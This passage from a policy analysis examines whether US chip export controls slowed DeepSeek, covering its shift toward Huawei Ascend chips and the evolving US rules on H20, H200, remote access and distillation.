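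A steady lag also doesn't prove that the controls have stopped having an effect. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since reasoning models arrived, compared with six a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals about eight points at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one. A Chinese lab that stays seven months behind as the frontier speeds up is therefore improving faster than before, but the gap in ability between its model and the best American one has more than doubled.

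The measured lags are fairly strong evidence against the claims that the controls have kept Chinese labs a year or more behind in publicly released models and that R1 marked the point at which China drew level. But they are little help in judging whether the controls have limited how many copies of a good model China can run, which Ball and Brundage thought was the most important aim. Taboga reports that K3, for example, produced 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to complete the same tests. K3's score, and so its lag in months, would have been the same if Moonshot had been able to serve a hundred times as many users.

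## DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek has increasingly turned to Huawei for the chips it needs to serve more users. By December 2026 it was answering a large volume of requests on Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. Training a model on a new chip is much harder than running it, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek has trained a released model on Ascends. It reportedly plans to train V5, its next major model, on them.

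### Why training is harder to move

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers and a fixed series of calculations. To run the model on a new chip, engineers write fast versions of those calculations for it and check that the results match the old chip's. Users' requests don't depend on each other, so a company can start with a few machines and add more. If a machine fails, another can take over its users within seconds.

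In training, thousands of chips have to finish each step together because every step changes weights they all share. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 2,048 chips, the size DeepSeek used for V3, would have a failure about once a day. Each failure would stop the run until the cluster reloaded its last saved state. If the chips failed ten times as often, the run would stop about every two and a half hours. Small arithmetic errors can also build up over weeks and ruin a run that had seemed to be going well.

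Training a model also needs far more memory than running it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fit into 25 processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each. A common training method stores three more numbers for every parameter, at four bytes each, to calculate its next adjustment. Those numbers would fill the memory of another 300 processors, and all the processors have to keep exchanging data over reliable links.

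### What has happened and what is only planned

| Date | Step | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Huawei and a partner run R1 on Ascend 910 chips | Confirmed in their technical paper |
| By August 2025 | DeepSeek fails to train R1's successor on Ascends | Reported, from unnamed sources |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek gives V3.1 a number format for coming Chinese chips | DeepSeek confirmed it |
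| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 with support for Ascends | DeepSeek confirmed it |
| June 2026 | A Huawei-led team post-trains V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascends | Shenzhen's government announced it |
| September 2026 | Liang expects training chips from Huawei within months | Reported, from unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek intends to install 160,000 Ascends | Reported plan |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek helps Huawei design future chips | Reported, from unnamed sources |
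| November 2026 | DeepSeek intends to train V5 on Ascends | Reported plan |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek serves users on Ascend 950s and publishes the code | The code is public; DeepSeek described the traffic |

### R1 on Huawei's machines

Within months of R1's release, Huawei's chips could run it well. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow did this with a system that joins 384 Ascend 910 chips through a single fast network. DeepSeek's H800 servers each joined only eight chips. The larger network suits a mixture-of-experts model like R1, which constantly sends data between chips. The engineers could spread R1 so widely that each processor held just one expert.

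Each chip processed 6,688 tokens of users' input a second. For answers, it generated 1,943 tokens a second while giving every user at least 20. When the engineers required about 67 tokens a second for each user, output per chip fell to 538 tokens a second. After they converted R1's numbers to 8-bit integers, its accuracy on 16 tests was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

Zuo and colleagues reported that their system beat published results for the H100 and H800 in tokens per unit of rated processing power, a measure that makes slower chips look better. Their figures imply that an Ascend 910 can perform about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against about 2,000 trillion for an H800. Buyers care more about the cost of each answer, and SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the Huawei system used significantly more power than Nvidia's rival server. Still, the system was a working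 service for a very large model only five months after R1 came out.

### The failed training run

Training on Huawei's Ascend chips reportedly went much worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing three people, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after R1's success. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that DeepSeek then ran into "persistent technical issues" while training R1's successor, R2. Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek delayed the model and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, but kept Huawei's for inference.

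In the published accounts, the unnamed sources did not identify a single cause. Western analysts had complained of unstable chips and slow links between them. Ritwik Gupta, a co-author of *Whack-a-Chip*, told the Financial Times that Huawei's software was thought to be worse than Nvidia's. All three problems would hurt training more than inference.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributed the delay to Huawei's chips. It added that DeepSeek's models still generated most of their text on Western hardware, so Huawei played only a minor role in 2025, even in inference.

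### V3.1 and V4

DeepSeek released V3.1 in the same month as the Financial Times story and said that the model's number format was meant for Chinese chips due out soon, but did not name the manufacturer. V3 stored most of its numbers in 8 bits, with a separate scale factor for each small group of them. V3.1 limits those factors to powers of two, so a chip can apply one by changing an exponent instead of doing a full multiplication. Huawei (2026) lists a closely related format, mxFP8, on its Ascend roadmap. The roadmap puts the first version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, in early 2026 and the second, the 950DT, at the end of the year.

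DeepSeek was therefore preparing its models for chips that nobody could yet buy. But choosing a number format is a small part of moving to them, and it does not make a large cluster more reliable.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with support for Huawei's Ascend chips. It promised to cut prices when Huawei's new systems arrived, but the cut applied only to inference. Traces that Will DePue found in V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

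### Post-training on 1,000 Ascends

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that researchers had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) named the participants as Huawei and three research institutions in the city. DeepSeek was not among them. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) credited Huawei with leading the project. The team did not need DeepSeek's help because V4's weights are public.

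One of the participants, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) a month later. It is presumably about the same project and gives the best available picture of what training on Ascends involves. With the standard open-source software, the chips did useful arithmetic at 11.67% of their top speed. The engineers raised that to 34.22%. A lab using the standard software would need almost three times as many chips or almost three times as long to do the same training.

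Before these improvements, communication took up 52.2% of the processors' time. The slowest computation was the backward step of V4's attention mechanism, which calculates how to adjust the weights during training. It took 17% of the computing time, but the units that do its arithmetic were busy for less than a tenth of that. Most of the rest was spent fetching and rearranging data. Inference never uses this step, so a chip that serves a model quickly can still be slow at training it.

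The engineers built an AI agent to rewrite the slow operations. It made the attention step about 1.2 times faster and one much simpler operation almost 12 times faster. They also merged long chains of tiny operations, which had been writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

Some of DeepSeek's methods did not carry over to Huawei's chips. The institute decided against a version of DualPipe, the schedule DeepSeek had designed so that V3's chips could compute while data moved between them. DualPipe stores extra copies of parts of the model, and the Huawei processors were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 gigabytes of memory. It would also have saved little time, since traffic to the experts made up only 14.5% of communication time on Huawei's fast network.

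The training raised V4-Pro's average score on problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, from 70.2% to 77.3%. But it was a much smaller job than building a model from scratch. The institute's test of long-term stability used V4-Flash, a smaller model, on 128 processors. It ran for 800 steps without a failure and covered at most 0.84 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the text in V3's pre-training.

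An Ascend 910C can perform roughly 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 34% efficiency, 1,000 of them would need about five months to repeat V3's pre-training, assuming nothing went wrong. DeepSeek's original run in 2024 took under two months.

### The plans of autumn 2026

At the leaked investor meeting in May, Liang said that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. According to ChinaTalk, he said he was buying them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, because DeepSeek could get other chips and its competitors needed Huawei's more. He was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, the subject investors asked about most, but gave few details.

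By September Liang seemed more committed. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people who said he had told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. That fits the roadmap, which schedules the 950DT for that quarter.

Bloomberg reported the same month that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia (summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). That is ten times the allotment Liang described in May. Even if each chip had only half the performance of an H100, they would together match 80,000 H100s, four times the stock Liang said DeepSeek had. Delivery could take more than a year, according to CBINEWS's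 *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

According to Bloomberg's sources, DeepSeek meant to use these chips for inference and had no plans at the time to train on them. On 3 November, the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascends. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives no start date or number of chips. DeepSeek may have changed its plans in those two months or set other Ascends aside for training, or some of the sources may be wrong.

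The two companies are also working together on future chips, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, dated 20 October, described the relationship as reportedly closer than is usual between supplier and customer.

DeepSeek can give Huawei useful advice, as its engineers' earlier request for separate communication hardware shows. But the next chips on Huawei's roadmap are the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, and the 970, due a year later. FAI estimated that developing a new generation of chips and getting it to users takes two to three years, so advice given in 2026 may come too late to change much in the 960.

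### Live traffic on the Ascend 950

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. The public version runs V4.1-Flash, one of its smaller models, on Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Ascends were already handling large-scale traffic for this model.

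DeepSeek also reported that each Ascend 950 brought in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens. When it calculated V3's training cost, DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 cost $2 an hour. An Ascend 950 could therefore cost several times as much to run and still cover its costs while busy. The $17.60 is revenue, not profit, and DeepSeek chose which workload to describe. Anyone with Ascend 950s can now test the code's speed, but outsiders can't check how much of DeepSeek's traffic these chips carry.

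This is nevertheless a clear change since 2025. In inference, Huawei has become a working supplier to DeepSeek. In training, it remains a hope.

### Did the controls drive DeepSeek to Huawei?

Opponents of the controls can point out that DeepSeek is now doing much of what Jensen Huang warned about. It is adapting its models to a rival's chips and giving the software away. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told the Global Times that small teams could now use Huawei's chips without starting from scratch. DeepSeek would probably have put far less effort into Ascends if Nvidia could have sold it Blackwells, since High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s when it was free to choose.

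Chinese officials also reportedly urged DeepSeek to use Ascends in early 2025, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China. After Washington let those sales resume that summer, Beijing reviewed the security of Nvidia's chips and urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones in the meantime, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Nvidia might therefore have lost some of DeepSeek's business even without American controls. But Beijing may have pushed harder because Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply, and the available evidence is not enough to separate the effect of Beijing's pressure from that of the controls.

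Supporters of the controls see the same events as a sign that the policy works. Almost two years after R1, DeepSeek still had no known model trained on Chinese chips. It had reportedly lost months on a failed attempt, and its engineers were rewriting software that already worked on Nvidia's hardware. A company accepts such delays and extra work only if the easier option is closed or restricted, as one would expect if the controls were working.

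The failed R2 run is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it looks. It shows that Huawei's Ascend chips were bad for training in 2025, but DeepSeek tried them because officials encouraged it to, and it still had Nvidia chips to go back to when the attempt failed. Liang's willingness in 2026 to pay a premium for any chips he could find is better evidence of a shortage.

Huawei's limited output complicates both arguments. If Huawei can already sell every Ascend it makes, an order from DeepSeek mostly takes chips from other Chinese companies and adds little to Huawei's sales. Huawei gains more from DeepSeek's engineering help, which brings better software and advice on design. That help is harder to measure than revenue, but it is more relevant to Huang's worry about losing programmers to a rival platform.

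The slow switch reflects US restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory as well as the ban on Nvidia's chips. Those restrictions limit how many Ascends Huawei can produce and how good they are. Ascends are in short supply, and DeepSeek has to share the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI describes as Huawei's flagship for 2026, with Alibaba, ByteDance and everyone else who cannot buy from Nvidia. If the American government lifted the restrictions on machines and memory but kept the ban on chip sales, DeepSeek could probably move to Huawei much faster.

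### What a V5 run on Ascends would show

If DeepSeek pre-trained V5 entirely on Ascends, it would prove that Huawei's chips, links and software can work together for weeks on a leading model. Neither R1's smooth performance on Huawei's systems nor a short round of post-training could prove that. Pre-training V5 this way would also seriously weaken the claim that Chinese labs need American chips to train such models.

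It would not show that China has enough of them. Suppose V5 takes 10^26 FLOP, the amount that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Suppose also that an Ascend 950 is half as fast as an H100 and that DeepSeek uses it at 35% of its top speed. With the 16,000 chips that Liang mentioned in May, the run would take

10^26 ÷ (16,000 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 36 million seconds,

or almost 14 months. With 160,000 chips it would take about six weeks. The same software could thus make V5 practical or hopeless, depending on how quickly Huawei delivers and how many of the chips DeepSeek can spare from serving users.

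"Trained on Ascend" could also mean very different things. DeepSeek might pre-train V5 on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's only for post-training, which took about 5% of the combined effort for V3 and R1. Or it might do the final run on Ascends after running all its experiments on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, Huawei and the Chinese government would all have reasons to call either a success. Useful disclosures would include the number of chips, the hours each stage took and how often the run stopped.

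If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, outsiders may not have to rely on those disclosures. DePue's method could show whether the random numbers used at the start of training came from an Nvidia chip. The test would not be conclusive, because a lab could generate those numbers on one chip and train on another. But traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in V5 would be a strong sign that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia again.

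## What US policymakers concluded

From the start, American politicians disagreed about the lessons of R1. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares crashed, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American companies. He also welcomed its cheaper method "because you don't have to spend as much money", Business Standard reported. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, used the same event to attack China over AI, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

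Two days later, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, took a harsher view at his confirmation hearing. He told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and that Chinese companies should "stop using our tools to compete with us", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also accused the company of stealing American intellectual property and promised rigorous enforcement. Channels TV (2025) quoted him as comparing export controls without tariffs to "whack-a-mole".

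Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, blamed Washington more than DeepSeek. In a letter to Lutnick in early 2025, they wrote that "DeepSeek is an export control failure" because the Commerce Department had given in to corporate lobbying and closed a loophole too late. Allen's history of the H800 supports their claim of delay. The senators' account implies a different remedy from Lutnick's, because stopping lawful sales requires a new rule rather than the police work that can stop smuggling.

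The first bills proposed other measures. On the day of Lutnick's hearing, Hawley introduced one that would have cut off trade and joint research in AI between the United States and China. In February, two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. Their bill addressed the app's data collection and did not cover chips.

### The Select Committee's recommendations

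On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, its report on the company. It called DeepSeek a warning that China could still innovate rapidly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them". Although a critic of the export controls could have said the same, the committee concluded that the controls should cover more, because it believed DeepSeek had relied on restricted chips and on copying American models. The evidence for both claims was weaker than the committee suggested.

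Several of its requests later became policy, at least for a time:

| What the committee asked for in April 2025 | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 | A licence requirement that month, then a return to sales in the summer |
| Control remote access to American chips | A BIS rule that took effect in November 2026 |
| Examine exports to places such as Singapore more closely | The same rule required licences for five more countries |
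| Make chips report their location in countries where smuggling is likely | The Chip Security Act, which the committee was still urging Congress to pass in 2026 |
| Give BIS more money | The committee still described enforcement as under-resourced in 2026 |
| Set standards to protect American models from distillation | The committee proposed treating distillation as industrial espionage in 2026 |

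The committee also wanted rewards for people who report violations and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. It proposed that BIS define dangerous models partly by what they can do, such as helping to make weapons, not only by how much computation went into them. DeepSeek's efficiency makes that sensible, since a limit on computation can miss a model that reaches the same ability with less.

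A second group of recommendations was meant to help agencies prepare for surprises. The Commerce Department would monitor Chinese progress and identify the most important researchers, data centres and smuggling networks. CAISI has since done part of this work by testing Chinese models. By late April, bipartisan bills to tighten the controls were pending, but the law firm Mintz (2025) considered it uncertain whether they would pass.

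### The H20 and the diffusion rule

Nvidia had already disclosed the licence requirement for the H20 when the House Select Committee on China published its report (Claims Journal, 2025), so the committee did not cause the restriction. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, with no mention of DeepSeek. But that week the administration was also considering penalties against DeepSeek and a ban on American use of its chatbot, according to a New York Times story cited by the Taipei Times (2025). The committee connected the restriction to DeepSeek in its press release, where it said that the administration was working to close the loophole Nvidia had used.

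The restriction fits Lin and Heim's earlier conclusion that Washington should not leave the next permitted chip on sale, because DeepSeek had done so well with the previous one. Nvidia objected that it would lose billions of dollars and that Huawei would gain its customers. Supporters of the restriction could repeat Lin and Heim's point that the restricted chip is valuable for inference.

In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued a week before R1 came out. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, partly to keep China from obtaining them through third countries. BIS said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of governments. Morrison Foerster also describes protests from industry and allies.

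DeepSeek played no part in that explanation. The decision implies that spreading American technology abroad mattered more than closing every route a Chinese lab might use to get it. Opponents feared that chips would leak through countries such as Malaysia. BIS could reply that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences under the 2023 rule, which it repeated in guidance in May 2026. In the same guidance, it told legitimate data centre operators that they did not have to stop existing use (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

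That summer, three months after stopping Nvidia's H20 sales to China, the administration assured the company that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, gave two reasons in television interviews. The sales were part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and selling China chips well below America's best would keep its programmers dependent on American technology. In January, by contrast, he had wanted Chinese companies to stop using American tools.

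Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, objected that DeepSeek had used H20s to develop its model, so easing the controls would help it build better ones. She was probably wrong about the chip, because DeepSeek reported training both V3 and R1 on H800s. Her objection is stronger for inference, since more H20s would have let DeepSeek serve more users. Shaheen also wrote that DeepSeek showed China's "diminishing reliance on the most advanced AI chips". If that is true, controls have to cover weaker chips to have much effect, as she argued, but controls on the best chips are also less useful.

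### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025, Trump agreed to H200 sales in return for 25% of the proceeds, but excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. He said the arrangement would support American jobs and taxpayers while protecting national security, and didn't cite DeepSeek as a reason.

His opponents cited DeepSeek. Four days after the announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that DeepSeek was "forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips" to keep training its models. The letter relied on press reports for the smuggling claim. In April, the committee had presented DeepSeek as proof that China could innovate under the controls, but by December it was presenting the company as proof that China was short of chips. Both claims can be true if Chinese engineers are inventive but still need American hardware.

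A group of House members defended the controls without relying on DeepSeek as evidence. In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Amo's office (2026), they wrote that years of strict controls had left China unable to produce the advanced chips its AI industry needs. They argued that Trump was giving up an advantage the controls had created. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators alleged that Nvidia had won the decision through personal lobbying and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom. They reminded Lutnick that he had favoured stronger controls at his confirmation hearing.

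BIS issued the rule for these sales on 15 January. The rule's stated purpose was to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and its explanation doesn't mention DeepSeek. BIS answered some of the objections by attaching conditions to the sales. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. Shipments to China of a given chip, such as Nvidia's H200, may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China or seven other places.

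The House Select Committee on the CCP found these conditions inadequate in a follow-up report later in 2026. It cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese companies. Those chips would have about 20 times the processing power of the stock that Liang said DeepSeek had in May. The committee added that every H200 uses scarce memory and packaging that American data centres also need. The certification on factory capacity, which BIS could cite in response, covers the plants that make processors but not the other companies that make the memory.

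The committee also quoted Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association, who said the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". His remark counts against the view that selling chips to China will keep it dependent on them.

### Chip sales in late 2026

Beijing did more than Congress to limit H200 sales. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

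The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, but stopped selling them there after that. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, announced this on 17 November and said the company's forecast included no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

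At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. That is at most a quarter of the number the committee feared, but those chips would provide about as much processing power as Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's whole Horinger site. Nvidia had expected far less in May, when it was unsure of earning anything. Defenders of the controls can therefore attribute part of any Chinese progress in 2027 to licensed chips.

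Nvidia's reasons for halting H200 sales to China are not entirely clear. China had been refusing most deliveries, and Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security. The US still permits H200 sales to China but not sales of Blackwell chips.

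### From sales to tracking, renting and copying

In January 2025, US policymakers mainly debated which chips Nvidia could sell. By 2026, they were also debating where the chips went after sale, who used them remotely, and what Chinese labs took from American models. DeepSeek's role varied by issue.

The committee at first drew on DeepSeek to argue for tracking chips. In April 2025, it cited the Singapore fraud case and recommended location checks. By 2026, it had a list of larger cases, including the $2.5 billion Super Micro indictment, most with no known connection to DeepSeek. The Chip Security Act would direct the commerce secretary to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, without specifying the technology. A location check can reveal that a chip has moved but not who is using it, so it would do nothing about rentals of chips that stay where they should be.

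Lawmakers were already concerned about chip rentals when DeepSeek released V3. The House had passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act more than three months earlier, in September 2024. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the bill would let BIS restrict cloud access the same way it restricts exports. The main examples in the committee's 2026 report were companies bigger than DeepSeek. Alibaba had reportedly trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so ByteDance's chips alone would roughly match Horinger in computing power.

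The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rentals in November 2026, without waiting for the bill. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention DeepSeek. It says the rule will stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. The Commerce Department had faced criticism over its handling of the controls, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help it respond.

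The rule controls the chips, not the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or several other countries. A data centre that already has the chips needs one if it starts serving such customers on that scale. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS counts the chips at linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

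The cluster that trained V3 would score about 32 million, well over the limit. The 512 chips used to turn V3 into R1 would score only about 8 million. A Chinese lab could therefore rent enough computing power abroad to repeat R1's training, if the data centre had few other Chinese customers. The threshold is much better suited to stopping large pre-training runs than to stopping small post-training runs on a model whose weights are public.

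The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, replacing a worldwide system with a narrower one aimed at countries where the administration sees a high risk of diversion. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

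One objection is the cost to American companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that other customers were waiting for Nvidia's newer chips, so total revenue would not fall. That is believable while chips are scarce, but would be less so if demand fell. Another objection is legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable, and the Select Committee had wanted Congress to give BIS explicit authority.

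DeepSeek mattered most in the debate over distillation. OpenAI told the committee in 2025 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and that DeepSeek, rather than an American lab, was the first company to reproduce its o-series reasoning models. DeepSeek's denial and its published method make the charge doubtful for R1, but the accusation put distillation on Washington's agenda.

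In its 2026 report, the committee asked Congress to treat unauthorised distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. Its proposed definition covers the use of fraudulent accounts and any breach of terms of service that forbid training a competing model on a developer's outputs. Under that wording, a developer could change what counts as an export offence by rewriting its terms. The committee also asked BIS to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. DeepSeek was still not on the list more than a year after officials first discussed penalties.

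### A short lead and two policies

Supporters of chip sales and supporters of tighter rules agreed that China was close behind. *DeepSeek Unmasked* opens with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the American lead was about three months, not 18. In June 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. The White House added that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

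Like Huang, Sacks argued that a complete ban would strengthen Huawei, so he wanted Nvidia to keep selling older chips in China. He did not call for selling China the best US chips. Lutnick made a similar distinction in 2026, when he assured senators that the United States was not selling China its "best chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. On this view, DeepSeek showed that a ban could not stop Chinese models, so Washington should protect its position in chips.

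The members of Congress who wanted tighter rules also thought the US lead was short, and concluded that the United States must not let it shrink. They saw computing power as the one thing China could not produce enough of. In 2026, the Select Committee accepted that the shortage had not stopped Chinese labs and had pushed them towards efficient models, which is close to Villasenor's argument. But it claimed that without Western equipment, chips, cloud services and stolen model capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". That goes too far, since it assumes that Chinese labs could not make do with their own chips and methods.

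The SCALE Act, one of the bills the committee supports, would tie the limit on exports to what China can already make in large numbers, so that American chips add little to what Chinese companies could buy at home. Sacks's argument, by contrast, depends on selling Nvidia chips that are better than Huawei's, since customers would otherwise have no reason to choose them. Any chip good enough to hold back Huawei would therefore also help labs such as DeepSeek. The choice between these approaches depends on whether a stronger Huawei in several years is worse for the United States than better-equipped Chinese labs now.

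Events have weakened Sacks's side of the argument, which depended on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy American chips freely. By December 2025, Sacks himself was saying that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to make its own chips. DeepSeek has apparently done what each side feared, using Blackwell chips for V4 while helping Huawei improve its own chips.
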